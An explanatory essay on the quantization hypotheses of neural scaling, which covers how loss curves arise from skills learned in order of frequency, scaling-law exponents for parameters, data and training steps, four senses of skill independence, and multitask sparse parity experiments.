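# How neural networks learn skills in order of frequency, and whether those skills are independent

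## Skills, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which are set during training by working through examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. During training it learns many skills, such as closing brackets, making verbs agree with their subjects, naming capital cities and adding numbers. Researchers who track these skills separately often find that they appear one after another, the commonly useful ones first, while the network's average error declines smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains both observations with a set of conjectures, the quantization hypotheses, which treat a network's knowledge as a collection of discrete units, each either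 present or absent. As first stated, the hypotheses also treat the units as independent of one another.

### How a network trains

Training needs a single number for how bad a prediction is. That number is the loss, and language models use a version of it known as cross-entropy. At every position in a text the model spreads probability over all the tokens that might come next, and the loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that it put on the token which actually came:

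ℓ = −ln p(correct token)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss on a whole body of text is the mean of these token losses, which can hide a lopsided distribution. The average loss of a decent language model comes largely from tokens it still predicts badly. Michaud and colleagues measured token losses on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of language models of increasing size from the research group EleutherAI. Losses close to zero were by far the most common but contributed very little to the mean. Most of it came from tokens to which the model had given a probability somewhere between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

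Gradient descent lowers the loss through a long series of small corrections. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The procedure computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves every weight w a little way downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the mean loss on the batch, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Each update is a training step, and large models go through many thousands of steps.

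Practitioners rarely use this rule unmodified. The optimiser is the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent applies the plain rule to randomly drawn batches. Adam, a popular optimiser that Michaud and colleagues used in their toy experiments, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and scales the update accordingly, so a weight with consistently small gradients can still change reasonably quickly.

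A low loss on the training examples may mean only that the network has memorised them, so researchers also compute the test loss (or validation loss) on examples kept out of training. The gap between the two losses depends a good deal on how often the training data is repeated. Much of the classical work on language models assumes one pass over a corpus so large that every batch is new. The alternative is to make many passes, or epochs, over a fixed set, so that a corpus of U unique tokens yields U × E tokens of training after E epochs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, expect training with many epochs to become more common, because computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of natural text. Repetition can lead the network to memorise its training data, which weight decay discourages by pulling the weights towards zero. When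 they trained a model of 257 million parameters repeatedly on 100 million tokens, its validation loss was 3.88 with an ordinary amount of weight decay and 3.42 with a much stronger, tuned amount.

The number of passes over the data also matters for claims about learning order. In a single pass, more steps also means more fresh examples, so when a network lacks an ability, it is hard to tell whether it needed more time or more examples. Repeated passes over a fixed set separate the two, because training continues without adding new examples. They can also produce grokking, in which a network memorises its training set early and only much later does well on new examples. Learning can also be sudden without this early memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks trained in a single pass whose training and test performance both start out poor, and which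 then abruptly master the whole task.

Most evidence about when a network learned something comes from checkpoints, copies of the weights that researchers save at intervals during training. Researchers can test each copy on the same examples and compare the results. If the network learns two things between consecutive checkpoints, they cannot tell from the copies which it learned first.

### Power laws and scaling laws

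A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent, as in y = c·x^(−a). Multiply x by ten and y always shrinks by the same factor, 10^a, wherever one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log c − a·log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. On axes where each equal distance stands for a multiplication by ten, a power law therefore plots as a straight line, and researchers usually spot one by that line.

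Word frequencies are the standard example of a power law. In a long text, the frequency of the r-th most common word is close to C/r^s, with the exponent s near 1. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. If the most common word occurs 60,000 times, the tenth most common should occur about 6,000 times, the hundredth 600 and the thousandth 60. If each word were instead half as frequent as the one before it, the tenth would occur 117 times and the twentieth would probably not occur at all. A power law has a long tail, in which many rare items together make up an appreciable share of the total.

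Real texts follow the law only roughly. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, cite exponents for language between 0.6 and 1.5. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* describes a second, steeper slope among the rarest words, with an exponent above 2. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English books. One version passed a formal statistical test over the whole range of frequencies for a little over 40 per cent of the books. A close fit is also easy to get. Linders and Louwerse made up a corpus with only ten distinct items in four frequency bands, and a power law still accounted for 98 per cent of the variance. A roughly straight line is therefore weak evidence that the frequencies of skills follow a power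 law, and skills are much harder to count than words.

Loss behaves in a similar way as networks grow. A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as the resources for training increase, and the usual form is

L(x) = L_∞ + A·x^(−α)

where x may be the number of parameters N, the number of training examples D or the number of training steps S. The exponents for these three cases are α_N, α_D and α_S. The constant L_∞ is a floor. Text is not fully predictable from what precedes it, so even an ideal model would have some loss left. It is the loss above the floor that plots as a straight line, and for this reason, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, a wrong guess at the floor distorts the exponent. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), researchers have found such laws across many vision and language tasks, over many orders of magnitude in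 parameters, data and computation.

The exponents for language are small. Michaud and colleagues fitted a power law directly to the mean loss of the first six Pythia models and measured an α_N of about 0.083, which means that a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 17 per cent, and a doubling by less than 6. They left out the seventh and largest model, which did not fit the line well. As Zhao stresses, a scaling "law" is an empirical regularity that holds for a family of comparable models and may fail outside it. The curves are also not perfectly smooth over a training run. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the improvement in loss typically slows rather abruptly early in training, so that on logarithmic axes the curve looks more like two straight pieces than one.

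### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Average loss is fairly predictable, but individual abilities are much less so. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that while validation loss can follow a smooth power law, performance on particular tasks may improve steadily, level off or get worse with scale. On some tasks, small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. Researchers call this emergence, and many use the same word for an ability that appears abruptly during a single training run. Some apparent jumps come from the scoring rule, since a pass mark can make steady progress look sudden. Michaud (2023), in a conference talk also titled *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, called abrupt change with scale "slightly controversial". If at least some of the jumps are real, we need to explain how abrupt changes in individual abilities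 can add up to a smooth fall in average loss.

An invented example shows that there need be no conflict. A network can learn five skills, and its test set has 32 examples that each need exactly one skill. The loss on an example is 1 until the network learns the skill it needs and 0 from then on. Sixteen examples need skill A, eight need B, four need C, two need D and one needs E. The last example needs a skill that the network never learns in this run. The network learns skills A to E at steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, respectively.

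| Step | Skill learned | Examples that need it | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 1.000 |
| 10 | A | 16 | 0.500 |
| 20 | B | 8 | 0.250 |
| 40 | C | 4 | 0.125 |
| 80 | D | 2 | 0.063 |
| 160 | E | 1 | 0.031 |

On any single example the loss falls off a cliff. The average is a sum of those cliffs, each weighted by the skill's use frequency, meaning the share of examples that need it (p_k for skill number k):

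L(t) = Σ p_k·ℓ_k(t) + 1/32

Here ℓ_k(t) is the loss on skill k's examples after step t, and the 1/32 is the example that stays unsolved. At these five steps, the average loss halves each time the number of steps doubles, so on logarithmic axes the five points lie exactly on a straight line with slope −1. An experimenter who saved checkpoints only at these steps would see a perfect power law, even though each skill is learned abruptly. Between the checkpoints the curve is a staircase, but with thousands of skills instead of five, and with each drop spread over a number of steps, the stairs would become too fine to see.

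The shape of the curve depends on the order in which the network learns the skills. If the order were reversed, with E learned at step 10 and A at step 160, the average would run 0.969, 0.906, 0.781, 0.531, 0.031. It would hardly move at first, then lose half its original height in a single drop at the end. A smooth, flattening curve therefore rules out some histories, including any in which a skill with a large weight is learned late. But thousands of equally common skills, learned in any order at suitably spaced times, would also give a smooth curve, so smoothness alone is poor evidence that frequent skills are learned first.

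A smooth average loss does not prove that its parts drop suddenly, because gradual parts also average out to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues conceded that it might be simpler to model scaling as smooth at every level. Settling the question requires measuring the parts separately. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt so far in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracking the loss on individual tokens of ordinary text in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training and then settled on a lower plateau. When they replaced every token's drop with one common shape and kept only the differences in timing, they could still reproduce the rate at which the average loss fell.

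This is good evidence that the averaging in the five-skill example also happens in real language models, but weaker evidence for discrete skills. Wang and colleagues fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve that allows only one drop, so their method captures the main drop and misses smaller ones. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss improved abruptly on some tokens, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Tokens also don't correspond one to one with skills, because predicting one word may draw on several things the network has learned, and one of those things may help predict millions of words.

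### What counts as a skill

A skill, as the term is used here, is a piece of knowledge or a computation that improves a network's predictions on some identifiable set of inputs. In this literature the term covers facts (the capital of France), grammatical rules (a plural subject takes a plural verb) and algorithms (how to add two numbers). Michaud and colleagues give the example of continuing the text "2534 + 7261 = ", where memorising answers soon becomes very inefficient and a network does better to compute the sum.

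The definition is loose and hard to tighten, partly because it is unclear how finely to divide skills. Addition might be one skill or two (adding digits and carrying), and the arithmetic doesn't determine which division a network uses. Michaud and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their units, which they call quanta, are indivisible. Whether trained networks contain such units is an empirical question.

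A second problem is that researchers identify skills in different ways. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) discusses earlier work that defines a skill by a cluster of data, so that whatever helps with those texts counts as the skill. Others look for a shared mechanism inside the network, or treat a sudden fall in loss as the sign that the network has learned a skill. These criteria can disagree. For example, a network might handle one cluster of texts with two mechanisms, or use one mechanism for two clusters. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) observes that a jump in performance on a task does not show whether the network acquired one reusable computation or made several partial acquisitions. A ranking of skills by frequency also depends partly on how researchers divide them, because splitting a common skill into ten narrower ones makes each of the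 ten rarer than the original.

The five-skill example assumed that a network learns skills in order of frequency. In natural text, common skills are often also simple, so an order that looks like frequency could be an order of difficulty. The example also assumed that skills are independent, since each training example needed one skill and the five learning times were fixed in advance. But a network that learns to add long numbers presumably has to recognise digits first. Independence includes several claims, about how losses add up, whether skills affect one another's learning times, whether some skills are prerequisites for others, and whether different skills occupy different parts of the network. A network could satisfy one of these and violate the rest.

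## The quantization hypotheses and what they predict

Michaud and colleagues put forward three conjectures about prediction problems such as modelling text.

- QH1, discrete skills: many natural prediction problems break down into a list of skills. A network has either learned a given skill or not, and its performance depends only on which skills it has.
- QH2, a natural order: some skills reduce the loss more than others, which puts the list in an order, the Q Sequence. Optimally trained networks learn the skills in that order, so their performance depends only on how many they have learned.
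- QH3, power-law frequencies: the frequencies with which networks use the skills in prediction follow a power law.

The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption of 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. It is unrelated to the more common meaning of "quantization" in machine learning, which is storing numbers at low precision.

Michaud and colleagues think QH1 is probably the riskiest assumption, because it requires everything a network learns to be discrete. QH2 simplifies the model more than the other hypotheses do. With five skills that are each present or absent, a network could be in any of 32 states. If networks always learn the skills in the same order, only six of these states can occur, and the number of skills learned, n, describes the network completely. Scaling would then only add skills, so a larger network should have every skill of a smaller one and some that come later in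 the order. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn.

The hypotheses also predict how performance on individual tasks changes as networks grow. If a task depends on one skill, or on several that lie close together in the sequence, performance should jump when networks become large enough to learn them. Performance should improve gradually on a task that draws on skills spread widely along the sequence. In principle, one could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text.

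### Usefulness and frequency

The order in QH2 is an order of usefulness. If learning skill k lowers the loss on the examples that need it from b_k to a_k, average loss falls by

u_k = p_k·(b_k − a_k)

which is the use frequency p_k multiplied by the loss saved. If 2 per cent of tokens need skill A, which lowers their loss by 0.5, and 1 per cent need skill B, which lowers theirs by 3, then learning A cuts average loss by 0.01 and learning B cuts it by 0.03. B comes first in the Q Sequence although it is only half as frequent. The order of usefulness is certain to match the order of frequency only if every skill saves the same loss, which Michaud and colleagues assume in their main derivation.

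QH2 is about "optimally trained" networks. If all skills take up equal room, a network with room for only n skills has the lowest loss when it holds the n most useful ones. But gradient descent does not compare skills and pick the best, so QH2 alone doesn't explain why it still tends to find the useful ones first.

### The loss after n skills

QH3 gives the use frequencies the form

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1), with α > 0

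where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. The derivation also assumes that each example needs one skill, and that the loss on an example is b before the network has learned this skill and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a·Σ_{k≤n} p_k + b·Σ_{k>n} p_k = a + (b − a)·Σ_{k>n} p_k

The last sum is the unlearned share, meaning the share of examples whose skill the network still lacks. An integral approximates it well when n is large:

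Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ (1/ζ(α+1))·∫_n^∞ x^−(α+1) dx = n^−α / (α·ζ(α+1))

The loss above the floor a is therefore proportional to n^−α. The frequencies have the exponent α+1, and summing the tail of a power law lowers its exponent by one.

For α = 1, the constant ζ(2) is π²/6, or about 1.645, and the first three frequencies are about 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07. The unlearned share is about 0.39 after one skill, 0.058 after ten and 0.006 after a hundred. The approximate formula gives 0.61, 0.061 and 0.0061, so it is poor for a single skill but quite accurate from about ten onwards.

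Language would be a far more extreme case. If α were 0.083, the parameter exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models, the most common skill would be needed for only about 8 per cent of tokens. A network that had learned a million skills would still lack the skill needed for about 30 per cent of tokens, and halving that share would require more than 4,000 times as many skills.

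Michaud and colleagues also work out what happens if skills save unequal amounts. In one variant, each skill predicts a particular token, and before learning it the network can only guess from how common the token is. The loss then starts at b_k = −ln p_k, which is higher for rarer skills. If learning the skill removes this loss entirely, the average loss after n skills is

L_n ≈ n^−α·(c_0 + c_1·ln n)

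where c_0 and c_1 depend only on α. For very large n the logarithm hardly matters, but its influence fades slowly. With α = 1, the curve's apparent exponent is about 0.78 between 10 and 100 skills, and still only 0.89 between 1,000 and 10,000. With α = 0.083 it would be about 0.05 after a million skills. So unless skills save roughly equal amounts, one cannot read the exponent of the frequencies directly off a loss curve.

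In the other variant, learning a skill multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor C for every skill. This lowers the loss on that token by ln C, which restores the exact power law. But C can be at most 1/p_1, or about 1.6 for α = 1, because no probability can exceed 1.

### From skills to parameters, data and training steps

Researchers can't yet count the skills in a language model, but they can count parameters, training examples and training steps. Relating the number of skills to any of these requires a further assumption.

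For parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill needs the same capacity of c parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/c skills, and substituting this for n gives

L − L_∞ ∝ N^−α, so α_N = α

For data, they consider training with many passes over a fixed set of D examples, and assume that the network learns a skill if the set contains at least τ examples that need it. About D·p_k examples need skill k, so the last skill learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1),

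n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and L − L_∞ ∝ D^−α/(α+1), so α_D = α/(α+1)

With α = 1 again, a million examples and τ = 100, the network learns a skill if at least one example in 10,000 needs it. Solving 0.61/n² = 0.0001 gives about 78 skills, and ten million examples would give about 247. Ten times the data therefore gives only 3.2 times as many skills and divides the unlearned share by 3.2, whereas ten times the parameters would divide it by ten. Each further skill is rarer than the last, so the dataset must be larger to contain τ examples of it, but the skill takes no more parameters to learn.

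The prediction for training steps assumes that the network makes a single pass over fresh data and that the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k. If the most frequent skill takes T steps, skill k takes T·k^(α+1). After S steps the network has learned about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) skills, so α_S = α/(α+1). With α = 1 and T = 100, the network learns the tenth skill at step 10,000 and the hundredth at step 1,000,000.

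The exponents for data and steps agree because both derivations assume that the network learns every skill after seeing the same number of relevant examples. For steps, this follows from a learning time proportional to 1/p_k. Michaud and colleagues justify the learning times only tentatively, suggesting that if the gradients for different skills shrink as a power law, the learning times may follow one too. If learning time were instead proportional to p_k^−γ, the exponent for steps, α_S, would change to α/(γ(α+1)), and on artificial parity tasks they found γ somewhat below 1.

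Nobody can observe α directly, but it drops out when one combines the results:

α_D = α_N / (α_N + 1)

The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent. Some other models of scaling predict that the two are equal, so comparing them is in principle a good test. The test is hard to apply to language because the two exponents would be close (an α_N of 0.083 implies an α_D of 0.077), and Michaud and colleagues found the published exponents too messy to show which prediction is right.

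### An earlier model of pure memorisation

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same data exponent for a learner that only memorises. Each example in his model is an item with a fixed label, such as a word to classify, and item k turns up with probability p_k. The learner stores every item it sees together with its label. If the next item is in the store it recalls the label, and otherwise it makes an error. One occurrence is therefore enough, which corresponds to τ = 1. After D examples the expected error is

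E_D = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

The factor (1 − p_k)^D is the probability that item k has not turned up so far, and p_k is the probability that it turns up next.

If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α+1, the expected error after D examples falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 1, Hutter approximates the frequencies by 1/k² and obtains an error of about 0.886/√D, which is 9 per cent after 100 examples and 0.9 per cent after 10,000. Most of the error comes from items with a probability near 1/D, because the learner has almost certainly seen the much more common items, and the much rarer ones seldom come up.

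Other distributions give different curves. The expected error falls exponentially if there are finitely many equally common items, but is proportional to 1/D if frequencies shrink exponentially from one item to the next. Since 1/D is also a power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes does not show that the frequencies in Hutter's model follow a power law. The exponent is better evidence, because it is below 1 in his power-law case and, as he notes, in most experiments. Under the quantization hypotheses, exponentially shrinking skill frequencies would also give a data exponent of 1, but loss would fall exponentially with the number of parameters. Parameter scaling is therefore the more direct test of QH3.

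Learning from single occurrences also makes the curves noisy, because chance determines whether a rare item has appeared yet. Hutter shows that the noise grows relative to the error as D increases, so a smooth curve requires averaging over many runs or over time within a long run. Michaud and colleagues reduce this noise by using a threshold well above 1. At τ = 100, random sampling changes the number of relevant examples by only about 10 per cent either way.

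The items in this model are completely independent, since seeing one reveals nothing about any other, but the same exponent can arise without this independence. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data in which high-level features expand into combinations of lower-level ones. When the expansion rules have power-law frequencies, classification error falls with the same exponent, α/(1+α), after a long initial phase whose length depends on the hierarchy. In next-token prediction, changing the frequencies left the long-run exponent unchanged. Finding α/(1+α) in an experiment would therefore not prove that the skills are independent, and when data is hierarchical, the frequencies may not determine the exponent.

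### Limited parameters and limited data together

When both parameters and data are limited, the simplest assumption is that the tighter limit determines how many skills a network learns. In the example with α = 1, a million examples are enough to learn 78 skills. If each skill takes 1,000 parameters, a network with 50,000 parameters learns only 50 of them, and more data doesn't help. Michaud and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic, because larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, and more of one resource can partly make up for less of the other.

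Xu and colleagues replace the sharp limit with a smooth one, drawing on an essay that Michaud published in 2026. Their setting is repeated training on U unique tokens, with as many epochs as help. The reciprocals of the two limits add up, so that

1/n ≈ A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α))

In the example, 1/50 + 1/78 gives about 30 skills, and more parameters or more data would each raise the number. Substituting this into the loss formula, with E for the floor, gives what they call the Quanta law:

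L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

They then add a constant ρ, which sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other, and call the result SoftQ:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Setting ρ to 1 recovers the Quanta law, and a very large ρ recovers the sharp limit. In both laws, the exponent is α for parameters alone and α/(1+α) for data alone.

The standard alternative is the Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which adds separate terms for parameters and data, A/N^α + B/U^β. It implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, tuning the training settings for each of the 20 combinations. Larger models gained more from the extra data, as a shared limit on skills would predict.

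They also compared a law by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeated tokens and surplus parameters have diminishing effects. They fitted each law to all 20 losses, then refitted it without the 400-million-token results and used it to predict them. Finally, they fitted each law to separate results from Kim and colleagues. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in the loss.

| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Predicting the 400M results | Results from Kim and colleagues |
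|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law impressively beats the Chinchilla and Muennighoff laws on every comparison, despite having the fewest constants. SoftQ does even better, although its extra constant does not come from any assumption about skills.

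The fitted values are harder to reconcile with the theory. SoftQ's α is 0.14 and its floor is 0.31 on Xu and colleagues' own results, compared with 0.59 and 2.44 on those from Kim and colleagues. If α described how often skills occur in text, it should not quadruple between two studies of such similar material, since Xu and colleagues took their training text from a collection that Kim and colleagues had prepared. When Xu and colleagues left out the 400-million-token results, the fitted floor fell almost to zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable. The experiments are good evidence that parameters and data jointly limit a common quantity, at least for fairly small models and a fourfold range of data, but much weaker evidence that this quantity is a number of discrete skills.

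### Four senses of independence

The derivations rely on the independence of skills in four different ways.

| Sense | Claim | Prediction that needs it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive loss | Each example needs one skill, so total loss is a frequency-weighted sum over skills | L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α, and through it all three exponents | The loss that a skill saves on given examples depends on which other skills the network has |
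| Separate learning times | How long a skill takes to learn does not depend on which other skills the network is learning | α_S = α/(α+1) | A skill's learning time changes when experimenters change the other skills in training but keep its own examples the same |
| No prerequisites | A network can learn any skill without having learned another one first | Networks learn skills in order of usefulness alone | Networks fail to learn a skill, however long they train on it, once experimenters remove the examples that teach another |
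| Separate parts | Different weights or neurons carry out different skills | α_N = α, in the simplest account of capacity | Disabling the weights behind one skill always damages unrelated skills as well |

Borrowing from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call an example monogenic if its prediction depends on a single skill and polygenic if it depends on several. Their derivation assumes that all examples are monogenic, but they believe that most tokens in natural language are polygenic, because predictions of many tokens improve at several model sizes. The loss can still be additive in a looser sense if each skill lowers it by a fixed amount regardless of the others. The shares p_k then add up to more than 1, and little else changes. The loss is not additive when skills interact. For example, an addition problem written in Roman numerals requires both addition and the ability to read Roman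 numerals, and having only one of these skills may be no better than having neither. The loss on such an example falls when the network learns the second skill, so the frequencies of the individual skills no longer determine the loss curve.

Testing whether skills have separate learning times is awkward, because adding a new skill to the training data usually reduces every other skill's share of it. A fair experiment has to keep the number of examples of the old skill in each batch constant. The derivation of α_S assumes that the network learns all skills in parallel from the first step. If it learned them one at a time, with skill k taking T·k^(α+1) steps, the first n skills would take about T·n^(α+2)/(α+2) steps. The exponent would then be α/(α+2), which for α = 1 is a third instead of a half. Frequent skills would come first in both cases, so the order in which a network learns its skills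 is not evidence that their learning times are separate.

Learning order also reveals little about which skills are prerequisites for others. If a network adds numbers by first recognising the digits, then every example that needs addition also needs digit recognition, so digit recognition must be at least as frequent. A network that learns digits before addition is therefore following both the order of frequency and the order of dependence. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to intervene, for instance by removing the examples that need only digit recognition and checking whether the network still learns to add. Prerequisites of this kind also break the strict form of additive loss, since the addition examples need two skills. An example that needs both addition and Roman numerals breaks it too, even though neither skill is a prerequisite for the other and a network can learn them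 in either order.

If each skill occupied a separate part of the network, that would justify assuming that each takes up c parameters, but the parameter exponent doesn't depend on this separation. Skills could share weights extensively, and α_N would still equal α as long as the number of skills that fit stayed proportional to N. The exponent changes if sharing lets later skills need fewer additional parameters. If the number of skills grew as N^g, α_N would be g·α. Separation also matters to Michaud and colleagues for another reason. They define a quantum as an indivisible computational module, and suggest that if the hypotheses are right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta. The list would be much less useful if the modules weren't separate.

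Michaud and colleagues list the assumption that quanta are independent among their model's limitations, and say it might make more sense to picture the quanta in a hierarchical dependency graph. A network could then learn a skill only after the skills it depends on, so it would have to learn every earlier skill in a long chain before a useful one at the end. Average loss might still follow a power law, as the error does for hierarchical data, but p_k alone would no longer determine when a network learns skill k.

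## Experiments with skills made independent by design

To test the hypotheses properly, researchers need to know which skills the data requires and how often. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, so Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem from 500 small tasks and chose how often each appeared. The tasks are versions of sparse parity, a puzzle already known to be hard for gradient descent.

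### Sparse parity

The parity of a group of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are. In sparse parity, the input is a random string of d bits, and the correct answer is the parity of m of them, always at the same positions. The network receives only the strings and answers, so it has to learn which positions matter.

The problem is hard because a partly correct guess does no better than chance. If positions 2, 5 and 7 matter and a learner has found 2 and 5, the parity of those two bits still matches the answer only half the time, because bit 7 is as likely to be 1 as 0. Only the full set of three predicts the answer, and the learner has to search for it among the 19,600 possible sets in a string of 50 bits. This search is the hard part. Little data is needed, since each example rules out about half of the wrong sets and 20 or so examples usually leave only the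 right one.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of small network on this problem, mostly with plain stochastic gradient descent. Nearly all could solve it for strings of up to 30 bits, with up to four of them relevant. The number of training steps needed grew roughly as a power of d, with a larger exponent when more bits were relevant. In a typical run, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time, then fell to zero fairly quickly.

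Barak and colleagues give good reasons to think the plateau is not a blind search that eventually gets lucky. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The learning time also depended heavily on the random initial weights and much less on the random draw of training examples.

The gradient explains what happens during the plateau. A single neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, parity becomes multiplication, and the slope for the weight on bit i depends on the average of (answer × bit i) over the examples that activate the neuron. This product is the parity of the other m − 1 relevant bits if bit i is relevant, because bit i cancels out, and the parity of m + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. Whether the neuron is active usually correlates more strongly with a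 parity of fewer bits, so the relevant weights have larger slopes. With two relevant bits out of 101 and all weights starting at 1, the slopes are about 0.04 for the relevant weights and 0.0004 for the rest.

The relevant weights therefore grow faster from the start, and the error drops once they have outgrown the others. So the claim that a network either has a skill or lacks it describes the loss on a parity task much better than it describes the weights. Even the sudden drop in error depends partly on the network. Barak and colleagues found that in wide networks whose neurons raised their input to a power, the error declined from the beginning, without a plateau.

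### Many parity tasks in one dataset

Multitask sparse parity combines many of these puzzles. Each input starts with a block of control bits, one per task, exactly one of which is 1. The remaining bits, called task bits, are random. Each task has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits, and the control bit that is 1 indicates which set determines the answer.

A small version might have three tasks and eight task bits:

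| Task | Control bits | Relevant positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1, 4, 6 |
| 2 | 010 | 2, 4, 7 |
| 3 | 001 | 3, 5, 8 |

In the input 010 10110010, the second control bit is on, so this is an example of task 2. The task bits at positions 2, 4 and 7 are 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the answer is 0. With control bits 001 and the same task bits, the relevant bits would be 1, 0 and 0, and the answer would be 1.

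This design guarantees two of the four senses of independence. Loss is additive because every example needs exactly one skill, and no task is a prerequisite for another because each has its own rule. The design also removes two complications found in ordinary text. First, every skill reduces the loss by the same amount on each example that needs it. Until a network learns a task, it can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or one bit. Once it has learned the task, the loss is close to zero. The order of usefulness is therefore the order of frequency. Second, all tasks have the same number of relevant bits, so the common ones are no easier than the rare ones.

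The design leaves open whether the network learns the tasks at separate times and whether it uses separate parts of itself for them. All the tasks pass through the same neurons, and an average task bit is relevant to 15 tasks, because there are 500 tasks with three relevant bits each and only 100 task bits.

### The experiment with 500 tasks

Michaud and colleagues used those numbers in their main experiment and set α to 0.4, so that p_k was proportional to k^−1.4. Each training batch contained 20,000 examples. On average, about 6,900 of them belonged to the most common task, 275 to the tenth, 11 to the hundredth and one to the last.

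The networks had a single hidden layer (one row of neurons between input and output) of 10 to 500 neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained them with Adam for 200,000 steps. To measure the effect of parameters, they varied the number of neurons and drew new examples for every batch. They measured the effect of training steps from individual runs. To measure the effect of data, they trained a sufficiently wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded the results at the point where the mean test loss was lowest, which is called early stopping.

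In all three cases, the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, and the mean loss followed an approximate power law. The loss on each task stayed flat before dropping, and the drops came at different times. Each task also had a rough minimum of parameters or data, below which the networks did not learn it. A similar experiment in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* shows roughly how much averaging smooths the curve. For parity tasks that did not build on one another, the drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task.

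The order was only rough. The hundredth task is just 1.4 per cent more common than the next one, so initial weights that slightly favour the rarer task could easily reverse their order. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the initial weights somewhat influenced which tasks a network learned, because the results were noisier when they varied the number of neurons. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) reports larger departures from the order. In its experiments with five parity tasks, narrow networks occasionally learned a rarer task in place of a more common one.

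None of this shows that the tasks had independent learning times, because Michaud and colleagues always trained all the tasks together and could not see whether a task would have taken longer or shorter without the others. Nam and colleagues came closer to testing this. They fitted one constant to a network learning a single task, then used it in a simplified, exactly solvable model to predict when a network with five tasks would learn each one. They predicted quite accurately when each task would begin to improve, although the real network took longer than predicted to finish learning it. This suggests that the five tasks interfered with each other very little. But five tasks are a much easier case than 500, and Nam and colleagues trained these networks with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

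### Where the exponents differed from the theory

The qualitative predictions held up well, but the exponents did not match.

| Quantity | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time of task k | proportional to p_k^−1 | proportional to p_k^−0.81 |
| Step exponent α_S, for α = 0.4 | 0.29 | about 0.45 |
| Parameter exponent α_N | α | below α when α was small, above it when α was large |
| Data exponent α_D | α/(α+1) | well above the prediction when α was small |

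The mismatches are useful mainly because they show which of the assumptions added to the three hypotheses fail.

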